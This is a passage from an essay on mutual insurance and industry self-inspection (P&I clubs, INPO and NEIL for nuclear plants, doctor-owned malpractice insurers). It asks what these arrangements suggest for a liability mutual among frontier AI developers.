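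The use of premiums also gives clubs a reason to undercharge their members, because a club that reports less premium income has a smaller share of the pool. The International Group of P&I Clubs warned in its *International Group Annual Review 2014/15* that clubs could do this by subsidising their rates with money from other business, and that this would undermine trust between them.

The clubs respond with rules that restrict how far one club may undercut another to win a ship from it. The rules in their *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) are based on the premise that when one member of a mutual pays too little, the others have to pay too much. European competition authorities have examined and allowed this restriction. As Gard explains, a club that breaks the rules may lose the right to share claims from the ships concerned. A committee of the other clubs can also bar it from claiming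 up to $150 million under the shared reinsurance for two years.

A claims record would be much less useful in a developers' mutual than in a shipowners' club, which can learn a good deal about an owner from ordinary cargo and injury claims. A developer with a 3 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident has a 74 percent chance of going ten years without one, compared with 90 percent for a developer whose yearly chance is 1 percent. If both went ten years without an accident, the mutual would hardly be able to tell them apart. It would need to count smaller incidents or rely on inspections.

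### Controls on the members

A club's managers decide whether to accept a ship and what to charge. They look at its age and type, its trade, its past claims and how its owner runs the rest of the fleet. They can refuse the ship, raise the premium or set a higher deductible.

The ship must also be in class, which means that an approved classification society has certified its hull and machinery. These societies write technical standards for ships and survey the ships regularly. If a ship falls out of class, its cover normally ends. The clubs therefore leave much of the routine technical inspection to organisations outside the mutual.

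Clubs also carry out their own condition surveys, especially of older ships or after a worrying series of claims. A surveyor lists defects for the owner to correct. Until the owner corrects them, the club can refuse to pay for losses they cause, and it can withdraw cover if the owner ignores them. Some clubs also inspect more widely. UK P&I Club's *Ship Inspection Programme* describes sending experts to examine members' ships in port.

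A club's threat to withdraw cover is serious because the law requires shipowners to insure against many liabilities, including oil pollution and the removal of wrecks. The clubs issue certificates, known as blue cards, which governments accept as proof that a ship has the required insurance. An owner who loses a club's cover must quickly find another acceptable insurer or stop trading. *Environmental governance and private actors* (2000) describes how governments use liability and compulsory insurance to encourage clubs to serve public goals.

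Clubs also normally exclude losses from risks that only a few members choose to run, such as handing cargo to someone who has not produced the original shipping documents. An owner who wants cover for such a risk can buy it separately for a fixed premium. Developers would likewise have to decide whether to share the resulting losses if one of them released a kind of model that the others considered reckless.

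Members must also use every legal right to limit their liability, to protect the common fund. The *Dali*'s owner and manager argued that their combined liability should be about $43.7 million, roughly 2 percent of what they later agreed to pay Maryland. This rule saves the other members money at the victims' expense, which supports the worry that members of a mutual will help each other resist claims.

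A club can make a supplementary call on its members if its ordinary claims exceed its premiums and reserves, which can happen without an enormous accident. Clubs with larger reserves are less likely to need one, and Gard notes that stricter capital rules since 2016 have left European clubs less free to rely on calls. Even so, Lloyd's List's *Shipowners may face billion-dollar hit for Baltimore bridge payout shortfall* reported that the American Club might have to make one.

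An owner who leaves a club still owes calls for the years in which the club insured its ships. Most prefer to settle at once by paying a release call, a final payment that ends the obligation. Suppose an owner paid $1 million in premiums in each of two years that are still open, and the club charges 15 percent for the more recent year and 5 percent for the earlier one. The owner pays $200,000 and owes nothing more, even if those years turn out badly. Brokers publish comparisons of the clubs' percentages, such as Gallagher's *Marine P&I Pre-renewal Review 2019* (2019), so owners can judge in advance what leaving would cost.

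### Who does the monitoring

Shipowners' clubs rely mostly on professional managers and surveyors. In *Mutuality at a Distance*, Bennett (2000) contrasts the clubs with older mutual societies, whose members knew each other and kept risks down through community ties. Because the world's shipowners are too scattered for that, the clubs employ central managers to set entry standards and premiums, handle claims and prevent losses. Bennett found that trust and informal knowledge still remained essential.

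Rough arithmetic shows why owners leave this to others. West's mutual insures about 121 million gross tons of ships. If a member has a claim that uses up the pool layer, West pays the first $10 million and about $6.9 million of the pool's share. Members share that cost by tonnage, so another member with a ship of 50,000 gross tons pays about $7,000. Cutting the first member's yearly chance of such a claim by one percentage point would save the ship's owner $70 a year. In the developers' example, B would save $16 million a year by doing the same for A.

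Large claims also raise the price of reinsurance for everybody. The UK P&I Club attributed this year's rate changes to recent losses, and the rate for container ships rose 15 percent. That adds about $6,700 a year for a container ship of 50,000 gross tons, which is far too little to make an owner inspect competitors' ships around the world.

Shipowners govern the clubs through representatives on the boards. A board can decide to pay for a loss that the rules do not list, because its directors know the trade. This is a kind of peer review, but the directors judge claims after the loss has happened.

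Müntzing reached a similar view in a master's thesis, *Mutuality in P&I Insurance* (2009). In Müntzing's account, mutual ownership gives a club no particular advantage in judging applicants, although information does spread informally among owners. It helps later, when the club wants members to spend money on preventing losses. Owners have more reason to accept such demands from an insurer they own, since any saving goes back to the membership.

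The twelve clubs resemble the five developers more than the thousands of shipowners do. Each club stands to lose millions of dollars from a large claim on another. London P&I (2026), for instance, partly blamed its latest underwriting result on its share of other clubs' earlier claims. The clubs constrain each other through the pool formula, the pricing rules and the penalties, but these controls mostly cover how a club charges its members and what it claims. They leave the condition of individual ships to that club's managers.

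Shipping is therefore better evidence for a shared inspectorate than for members inspecting each other. We can learn little from it about whether a developer with $1.6 billion at stake would watch a rival, because no shipowner has ever had that much to lose from another's accident.

### Whether clubs make ships safer

A club might improve its members' ships, or it might help bad owners to stay in business by sharing their losses. Nigel Carden, deputy chairman of a company that manages clubs, raised this question in a paper responding to the *Rapport sur la suppression de l'assurance de la navigation sous-normes* (2004). The OECD had commissioned that study to examine whether marine insurers could help to reduce substandard shipping.

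The clearest figures come from port state control, in which officials inspect foreign ships visiting their country's ports, record deficiencies and can detain dangerous ships. Intercargo, an association of dry cargo shipowners, compared bulk carriers by insurer in 2012. According to UK P&I Club's *UK Club comes top of Intercargo study on Port State Control benchmarking*, inspectors found an average of 2.16 deficiencies per inspection on ships insured by International Group clubs and 5.32 on ships insured elsewhere. The UK Club's own ships averaged 1.42. Intercargo called the results "unambiguous support" for the view that ships in Group clubs tend to do better.

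The figures support that view, but they do not show that the clubs caused the difference. They are simple averages with no reported adjustment for a ship's age, flag or owner. For example, if 80 ships have two deficiencies each and another 20 have five, a club that accepts only the 80 will have a much better average than the ships it rejects, even if no ship has been repaired.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of mutual ownership either, because Intercargo compared vessels in Group clubs with vessels in clubs outside the Group, which may also have been mutuals. Stricter entry standards, larger reserves or richer owners could each explain the gap.

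*UK Club best on PSC compliance*, in Maritime Risk International, reported that the UK Club believed its loss prevention was working. The club's average had fallen from 1.82 deficiencies in 2011 to 1.42 in 2012, a drop of 22 percent. But the average for the whole Group fell by 19 percent, from 2.67 to 2.16. Most of the UK Club's improvement therefore matched a trend across the other clubs, and a one-year change could also come from different ships joining or different inspections.

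Deficiencies are only a partial measure of safety. A study reported by TradeWinds found that more than 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port state inspection that year. A better test would follow ships before and after they joined a club and compare them with similar ships that stayed outside, using accidents as well as deficiencies. Without such a comparison, the evidence that clubs improve bad owners remains thin.

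Some insurers tolerate bad conduct. In *Curbing dark activity at sea*, Bunwaree describes marine insurers in England that cover fishing vessels even though the vessels switch off their mandatory tracking systems. Bunwaree argues that the insurers enable this practice because the vessels could not operate without insurance. This evidence concerns fishing vessels and marine insurers in general, not the large clubs specifically, but it shows that requiring insurance achieves little if insurers will cover almost anyone.

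Bennett (2001) concluded in *Mutual risk* that the clubs make a "modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation. Selecting good owners may be part of that contribution. A club that turns away a dangerous ship protects its members from paying that ship's claims, but the sea becomes safer only if the owner repairs the ship or stops sailing it.

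## Setting standards and inspecting members: nuclear operators

Shipowners have too little at stake in each other's accidents to inspect each other's ships, but the largest American nuclear operator could owe $3.5 billion after an accident at another company's plant. The nuclear operators also run their own inspectorate, which borrows engineers from each company to examine the others' plants. This inspectorate is the nearest existing model for the one that five AI developers might jointly fund.

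### Who pays after a reactor accident

Three organisations and one law divide the work, and people often confuse them.

American Nuclear Insurers is a pool of commercial insurers. It pays claims from the public for injuries, damaged property and the cost of evacuating. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of this cover for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. (The commission, or NRC, is the federal agency that licenses reactors.)

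If the public's losses exceed the $500 million covered by insurers, the Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all reactors share the rest through a call, which nuclear sources term a "retrospective premium". The call can reach about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 percent if that is not enough, for a total of roughly $166 million. With 95 reactors taking part, the calls could raise about $15.8 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so the full sum would take almost seven years to arrive. This limit protects the owners' finances but could keep victims waiting. If losses exceeded the roughly $16.3 billion available from insurers and owners together, Congress would have to decide what to do. No accident has yet used up the insurers' share, even when it was smaller, so no owner has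 ever paid a call.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual, pays for damage to their own plants and for losses during long outages. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL sells it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for running a nuclear plant and sends teams to check whether operators meet them, but it does not insure anyone.

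| | What it is | What it does after an accident at A's plant |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | Pool of commercial insurers | Pays the public's claims up to $500 million |
| Price-Anderson Act | Federal law | Makes all reactor owners pay up to $15.8 billion more |
| NEIL | Mutual | Pays A for its damaged plant and long outage |
| INPO | Industry inspectorate | Tells the other operators what went wrong |

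Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $10 billion of harm to the public. The insurers pay $500 million, and the owners pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. Constellation, the largest American operator, reports in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, that its share of the maximum call is about $3.5 billion. It would owe about $2.1 billion for the $10 billion accident. In a pool with equal shares and no retention, each of the five developers would owe slightly less, $2 billion, for the same loss.

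But a severe reactor accident is much less likely than the 1 percent a year in the developers' example. If Constellation could cut the yearly chance of one at another company's reactor from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would save an expected $210,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one inspector. The calls also do little to reward care, because the owner of the damaged reactor owes the same amount per reactor as everybody else. Operators had stronger reasons than the Price-Anderson Act to watch each other, and most of those reasons became obvious in 1979.

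### What Three Mile Island changed

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed it in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

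President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, and in December 1979 he called on the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. INPO's founders cited this statement when they briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on their plans, although they preferred the term "benchmarks of excellence" to "standards". They wanted operators to aim higher than the legal minimum, which was the NRC's responsibility.

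Insurers had $140 million available for the public's claims and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They asked for any unused money back, and the families returned several thousand dollars.

The plant's owner lost much more. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, and the company had only $300 million of property insurance. It also had to buy electricity to replace the plant's lost output. Operators already had a mutual for damage to their plants, Nuclear Mutual Limited. In 1980 they founded NEIL to provide further property cover and to insure long outages (*A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*), and the older mutual later merged into it. The NRC began requiring on-site insurance after the accident because it feared that another owner might be unable to pay for a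 cleanup.

The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), describes the position of nuclear operators after the 1979 accident. Any one of them could ruin the others' business, because a second meltdown might have turned the public and Congress against nuclear power altogether. The operators acted on this risk to their reputation only after the accident, though they then did so within months.

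### How INPO inspects a plant

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO's 22 members include every American company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant. Their dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each one has, cover most of INPO's $110 million budget. The budget comes to a little over $1 million per reactor. Chief executives from the member companies sit on INPO's board. An advisory council of outsiders, such as scientists and business executives, reviews INPO's work but cannot overrule the board.

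About 375 people work at INPO, including some 70 on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. Operators were also due to supply about 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager might spend a few weeks examining another company's pumps and return with ideas for improving those at their own plant. Borrowed staff know current practice better than permanent inspectors could, but they may hesitate to criticize a plant harshly when its staff will one day inspect theirs.

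An evaluation starts from written standards for 15 areas of a plant's work, such as maintenance, radiation protection and training. INPO writes the standards with its members and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, its international counterpart. Before a visit, the evaluators study the plant's data and watch its staff at a busy time, often while the reactor is shut down for refuelling.

Teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a smaller one. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts. A smaller review may need only four people at a good plant, and more at a weak one. In both, the evaluators watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies.

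Evaluators also follow ordinary jobs from start to finish. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a two-week visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, where 20 evaluators identified five strengths and two areas for improvement. *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (USA Communications, 2019) describes an INPO trial in which the team spent a week at the Minnesota plant and a week in Atlanta drafting its report. A smaller group then returned to the plant to check the findings.

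The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. It may add impressions it cannot fully document, so the company can address a problem before it shows up in the data. INPO also rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had done. An executive whose plant had a bad rating had to face peers who would suffer if it had an accident.

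INPO then checks that the plant has corrected its problems. INPO staff review every plant's data twice a quarter and put the weakest plants under closer supervision. If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also expects operators to report their own violations of federal rules, and tells the NRC if they don't.

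Operators also report incidents between visits, the most urgent within six working days. INPO sends the lessons to all its members, so crews should now hear about a stuck valve at another plant. It can make its recommendations mandatory, and the next evaluation team checks whether the plant has carried them out.

### How insurance gives the ratings force

NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). An operator that lost its INPO membership could lose its NEIL cover, and without that cover it would break the NRC's insurance rule and could not lawfully run its reactors. INPO, a private body, therefore has something close to the power to close a plant.

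No American operator has lost its INPO membership. The threat of expulsion may have worked so well that INPO never needed to carry it out, but expulsion is too drastic for most purposes. Few chief executives would vote to close a plant that supplies a million homes because its maintenance records were poor, and the plant's managers know this.

Ordinary pressure on members has to come from premiums. Members authorise INPO to send its evaluation reports to NEIL, and INPO states that the results affect what members pay. The extra premiums look small beside the cost of an idle reactor. AM Best (2025), which rates insurers' finances, reports that NEIL can call on each member for up to ten times its yearly premium. Constellation puts its maximum call at $297 million, which implies a yearly premium of about $30 million for a fleet of some 21 reactors. If a bad rating raised that premium by a fifth,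 Constellation would pay $6 million more a year. A large reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about that much revenue in a week offline.

Members also receive payments in good years. NEIL returned $44 million to Constellation for 2024 and an estimated $114 million for 2025, nearly four times the implied premium. Members that expect such payments have a reason to care about one another's losses, though the payments can also shrink for reasons outside reactor operators' control. In 2024 NEIL made an underwriting loss, mostly because of wildfires.

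NEIL holds enough capital to pay for two losses at its full policy limits, and it has never made a call on its members. It still requires each member to keep an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that members could pay a call if one came. This addresses in advance a problem that the shipowners' clubs face after a loss, when some members may be unable to pay. A developers' mutual would need a similar rule, because young companies that spend heavily on computing might be rich one year and short of cash the next.

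NEIL relies partly on INPO but has its own loss control standards, covering areas such as fire protection and machinery upkeep, and its engineers visit plants to check that they comply. American Nuclear Insurers also sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. INPO looks at how well people run a plant, while the insurers concentrate on what might cost them money, so a plant with good sprinklers but tired operators could satisfy the insurers and still worry INPO.

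### Peach Bottom: three years of warnings

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in the 1980s. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long letter describing the plant's decline. Austin, then the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), so it gives a rare view of what INPO does when a member resists.

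INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline in December 1984. Managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and plant managers believed that head office might overrule them if they tried. The evaluators returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". When the company's managers became defensive, Pate wrote again, and in April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to raise the matter in person. The NRC was sending similar warnings. In October 1986 INPO raised the rating to 4.

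On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. According to the agency's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. Pate's chronology does not suggest that teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had ever seen anyone asleep. The NRC heard about it from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, without success.

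The company asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company ignored much of the advice and blamed the plant's operators, while INPO and the panel blamed head office. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. That December the company at first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. An INPO manager eventually read the file, which contained allegations that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands in the control room, and that everyone there had once been asleep.

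In his letter, Pate told the board that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at head office. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Together, these recipients could affect the plant's insurance, its funding and its permission to restart.

In his covering letter to the NRC, dated 29 January, Austin accepted responsibility but maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to TMIA, a campaign group. Trout, drawing on Rees, credits INPO with getting both Austin and the chief executive removed. When the company went before the NRC to discuss restarting the plant, it had a new chief executive and new reactor managers. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, had told a senator that the restart would require substantial changes in personnel at every level of the company. The NRC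 also gave the company the largest fine it had ever imposed on a utility (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1988).

Rees treats Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power, and by early 1988 INPO did have that power. It could tell a board of directors that its senior managers were the problem, which is harder for a regulator that inspects for violations of specific rules. But INPO had given the plant its worst rating more than a year before the shutdown, and the reactors had kept running. Insurance did not obviously help either. NEIL had required access to INPO's reports on the plant since 1984, yet Pate's list of 31 events includes no action by NEIL. The company gave in only after the NRC had closed the plant and it was losing money every day.

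### Davis-Besse: what the inspectors missed

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where an earlier incident with a stuck valve should have served as a warning to Three Mile Island's operators, found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose coolant and depended on its emergency systems.

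FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. INPO's teams were visiting plants about every two years, so they had opportunities to notice the leak, but they didn't stop it. INPO started a programme of visits in 2003 to look for such problems, after what it calls in its chapter "several notable events" involving leaks and corrosion.

The NRC did no better. It suspected that nozzles were cracking at plants of this design, and its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision.

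FirstEnergy also sought payment from NEIL. To support the claim, its consultants argued that the cavity had grown much faster than the company had told the NRC, and the NRC demanded an explanation. An insured firm gains from describing its accident as sudden, so its claim may understate how long the warning signs were there, which is what a regulator wants to know. A developers' mutual that used its claims files to learn about safety would have the same problem.

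At Peach Bottom the inspectors saw the problem but lacked the power to fix it. At Davis-Besse they missed the problem, so stronger penalties for a bad rating would not have helped. Shared inspectors can also miss the same problem at every company. If five developers each ran their own safety tests, one might test for something the others had not, but if all five adopted the inspectorate's tests, a gap in those tests would affect every model.

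### Whether plants became safer, and why

American plants have become far more reliable since INPO began. In 2010 James Ellis, then its chief executive, told the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. The average plant's output had risen from 63 percent of what was possible to more than 91 percent. INPO now reports a median above 93 percent on a similar measure, and radiation doses to workers close to their lowest ever.

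Progress has slowed now that performance is high. Automatic shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. The industry also wants to cut "consequential events", its term for the more serious failures, to half their 2021 level, but INPO admits that this is proving difficult.

These numbers measure safety only indirectly. Unplanned shutdowns cost money, so an owner would want fewer of them even without any concern for safety. Keeping a reactor running can also be the wrong choice. If FirstEnergy had shut Davis-Besse earlier for an inspection, the plant's production record would have been worse, but its reactor lid would have been in better condition. The figures also come largely from the operators, who send them to INPO, and the NRC uses some of INPO's data in its own oversight.

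No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record is too short to show that the risk is tiny. The country's reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If each had a 1 in 1,500 chance of melting down every year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no meltdown in that time. At that rate, today's 95 reactors would have one meltdown about every 16 years. The record rules out only risks much higher than this.

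The NRC's regulation is the most obvious rival explanation for the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new equipment, better training and clearer emergency procedures, and it stationed inspectors at the plants. INPO began at the same time, and every operator joined. No group of American plants had the new regulations without INPO, so nobody can compare plants under those regulations with and without it.

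From the late 1990s, many states also opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies whose income depended on the open market. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation that followed were associated with a 10 percent rise in the reactors' operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. In 2014, Catherine Hausman examined whether the new owners had neglected safety. She compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, using measures such as fires, events that could start an accident, and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

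Hausman's result matters for AI developers because it suggests that a profit motive need not undermine safety. But the new owners were still regulated by the NRC and belonged to INPO, so the study doesn't show what effect competition would have had without either body. The large improvements of the 1980s came before the sales, so the sales cannot explain them.

Operators also gained experience with reactors that hardly changed, and some of the most troublesome ones closed. Suppose 100 reactors average two unplanned shutdowns a year, and the ten worst average eight. If those ten close, the other 90 average about 1.3, even though none of them has improved.

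INPO can cite campaigns against particular problems, such as main generator failures. Those failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to five. The industry started special review visits in 2004, and INPO suspended them when performance recovered. The visits may well have helped, but INPO tends to start such campaigns when a problem is at its worst, and such problems often ease without intervention.

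INPO very probably helped reduce plant breakdowns, since it found weaknesses, spread solutions and had the access to check them. The evidence that it made meltdowns less likely is much weaker.

### What frontier developers lack

When the operators founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators. If one operator's plant closed, the others did not gain its customers, so they could lend it their best engineers without harming their own business. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout writes that their race for market share could decide which of them survive. A researcher on loan to the inspectorate for 18 months might learn training methods worth billions to their own employer.

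INPO reports that operators kept sharing safety information after electricity markets opened to competition, which is encouraging. But nuclear operators all sell the same product, and none can win the whole market with a secret improvement, so they risk much less competitively by being open than AI developers would.

Reactors also stay the same for decades, so INPO can write a standard, inspect a plant and return two years later to the same machine. Developers replace their leading models several times a year, so inspections every two years would miss whole generations. INPO's reviews of data between visits would be easier to copy than the visits. But AI researchers are still working out which incidents are early signs of a catastrophe, whereas nuclear engineers know fairly well which small failures could lead to a meltdown.

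A nuclear operator also stands to lose its own plant in an accident. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about 14 times what insurers paid for the public's claims. NEIL now covers part of such a loss, but the owner would still have a ruined reactor and a damaged company. An AI model could cause $10 billion of harm to other people without damaging its developer's data centres, so liability and the mutual's calls on its members would have to supply the motive for safety that nuclear operators get from the risk to their own plants.

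The NRC may be the hardest part of the arrangement to replace. Trout's 2024 paper lists a constant threat of regulation, along with peer pressure and fragile public trust, among the conditions that made nuclear self-policing work. That threat can weaken. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes a 2024 law that called on the NRC to license and regulate plants more efficiently, followed by executive orders from President Trump in May 2025. The NRC can still close a reactor, but no American agency licenses frontier models in that way. If a developers' inspectorate gave a member a 5 and the member carried on, as Philadelphia Electric did, there might be nobody to order a shutdown.

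## Selecting, pricing and removing members: doctors' malpractice insurers

Expelling a nuclear operator could mean closing a power plant, which may be why INPO has never done it. A doctors' insurer can expel a member with much less disruption, because losing one of, say, 8,000 members hardly affects the rest. American doctors have owned such insurers since the 1970s, long enough to show how the insurers set members' premiums and how often they punish members.

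### The crisis of the 1970s

Between 1960 and 1972, the price of a given amount of malpractice cover rose sevenfold for American physicians and tenfold for surgeons. Posner (1986) reports in *Trends in Medical Malpractice Insurance, 1970-1985* that premiums then rose by up to 500 percent in some states during the crisis of the mid-1970s. Posner, who arranged malpractice insurance at the broker Marsh & McLennan, blames the growing number and cost of claims, insurers' delay in raising prices, and a fall in the stock market that had reduced their capital. Anderson recalls in *It's Time to Reset the Medical Malpractice Insurance Conversation* that thousands of doctors faced losing their policies.

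Medical societies and other doctors' groups founded nearly forty insurers between 1975 and 1982. Commercial insurers called them "bedpan mutuals", according to Rough Notes' *Critical Issue Report*. The founders needed cover, and many also believed practising doctors would be better than outsiders at preventing injuries and settling claims fairly. Reinsurance was easy to buy at the time, so a new company could pass on the part of each claim it could not afford. A typical doctor-owned insurer paid the first $200,000 to $500,000 of a claim itself.

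By the mid-1980s, insurers sponsored by doctors and hospitals collected more than half of the country's $2 billion in yearly malpractice premiums. According to a letter in Claims Journal (2003), at least 60 percent of doctors had doctor-owned insurers. Mergers have since made the share harder to determine. White's *Why It's Vital to Choose a Doctor-Owned Medical Malpractice Insurer* describes shareholder-owned and doctor-owned companies buying each other. Many doctors also now work for hospitals that insure themselves.

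### Choosing, pricing and sanctioning a member

A surgeon applying to a doctor-owned insurer reports their training, the operations they perform, past claims, and any trouble with hospitals or the licensing board. Staff can accept routine applicants and look up the price. They refer doubtful ones to a committee of member doctors, who can judge whether four claims in five years suggest carelessness or a practice full of difficult cases. Many states keep such reviews out of court. Lei and Schmit (2008) hypothesise in *Influences of Organizational Form on Medical Malpractice Insurer Operations* that doctor-run insurers are better informed and more conservative than others, and reviews by member doctors would be one reason.

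The price of malpractice insurance depends mainly on the doctor's specialty. Rolph (1991), in *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*, studied the Medical Inter-Insurance Exchange of New Jersey, which insured about 8,000 doctors, or 70 percent of those practising in the state. In 1988 the exchange charged a pathologist about $4,000 a year and a neurosurgeon $42,000. Some insurers then adjust the price for the doctor's own record. MICA, for example, offered a 20 percent discount after five years without a claim, and could add a surcharge after two claims in three years if negligence had played some part.

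An insurer that is still worried can bar the surgeon from certain operations, require them to take a course, or have a colleague supervise them. Finally, it can refuse to renew the policy. Hospitals commonly require their doctors to have cover, so the surgeon would have to find another insurer, probably at a much higher price.

William Schwartz and Daniel Mendelson examined how often doctor-owned insurers took such steps in a 1989 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They drew on a 1986 survey of the companies, and Rolph gives these results for the 31 that replied:

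| Measure | Share of insurers using it |
|---|---|
| Premium surcharge | 90 percent |
| Restriction on practice | 87 percent |
| Further training | 42 percent |
| Supervision | 36 percent |
| Retention paid by the doctor | 13 percent |
| Percentage of each claim paid by the doctor | 3 percent |

Nearly all the insurers could impose sanctions, but they seldom did. Restrictions, training and supervision affected fewer than 1 percent of policyholders, and insurers rarely cancelled a policy. Rolph cites research by the economist Frank Sloan and colleagues, who found that most programmes surcharged fewer than 1 percent of doctors and at most doubled their premiums. Most insurers chose a surcharge that seemed a suitable "slap on the wrist" rather than calculating it from the doctor's expected claims.

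Insurers avoided retentions because a doctor who pays the first part of a claim may disagree with the insurer about whether to settle. A developers' mutual would have the same problem. Suppose A's victims offer to settle for $2 billion, and a trial would give A an even chance of owing nothing or $10 billion. Settling would cost A its $2 billion retention. A trial would cost it $1.8 billion on average, half of the $3.6 billion it would pay if it lost, so A would prefer a trial. Its four peers would pay nothing if A settled, but an average of $800 million each if it went to trial. The mutual would therefore need some say over settlements.

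### Reluctant colleagues or poor information

Doctors may dislike punishing other doctors. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, cites a 2003 *Business Week* article that described doctor-owned mutuals as "loathe to sanction colleagues by denying them insurance". That is plausible, but a low rate of sanctions does not prove reluctance, because the insurers may not have known which doctors to punish.

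Rolph tested this with the New Jersey exchange's records from 1977 to 1987. Even if every doctor in a specialty were equally likely to cause a paid claim, a few would have two or three by bad luck, so Rolph compared the actual pattern with the one that luck alone would produce. In eight of the eleven groups of specialties, claims were more concentrated than luck could easily explain. In those groups, a typical high-risk doctor could expect between 4 and 32 times as many paid claims as a typical low-risk colleague.

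It was much harder to identify the careless doctors. The exchange had only about five paid claims per hundred doctors each year, so most careless doctors had no paid claims over any short period. Rolph calculated the premiums that five years of claims would justify. An anaesthetist with no paid claims would pay $16,000 instead of $19,000, while a dermatologist who performed major surgery and had two paid claims would pay $24,000 instead of $13,000. But the records would justify more than doubling the premium for only about one doctor in 200, and those doctors accounted for less than 2 percent of paid claims, so an insurer would have avoided few claims by dropping them.

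The low rate of sanctions is therefore close to what claims counts alone could support. Insurers still bear some blame, because they could read the files behind the claims and ask other doctors about them. Rolph expected more detail about each doctor's practice to improve the predictions. Fear of surcharges might also make doctors who never receive one more careful, although nobody had managed to measure this.

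The size of a doctor's past claims was even less useful than their number. Within a specialty, doctors did not differ consistently in how much their paid claims cost, because damages depend mostly on how badly the patient was hurt. The shipowners' clubs long took a similar view of their largest claims. Likewise, a developer with many small incidents might not be the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

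Ordinary pricing gives an individual doctor little reason to be careful. The Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* points out that when premiums barely depend on a doctor's own record, all the doctors in the same specialty and area share the cost of a negligent act, and that only about 10 percent of negligent cases lead to a claim. The other members also have little reason to monitor their colleagues. If the New Jersey exchange itself paid the first $300,000 of a claim, each of its 8,000 members would pay about $38.

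Sloan and Chepke (2008), in *Medical Malpractice*, found no evidence that the threat of lawsuits deters medical injuries, although such evidence exists for drivers and for bars that serve drunk customers. They suggest this may be because injuries are harder to prevent in medicine and too few injured patients sue. Insurance may also weaken the threat, but this is hard to test because almost all doctors are insured.

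### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthetists had a stronger reason to act together. In the early 1980s they made up 3 percent of insured doctors but accounted for 11 percent of the money paid for injuries, and insurers charged the whole specialty accordingly. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started several safety programmes. One was the Closed Claims Project, which its director, Cheney, describes in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (1999).

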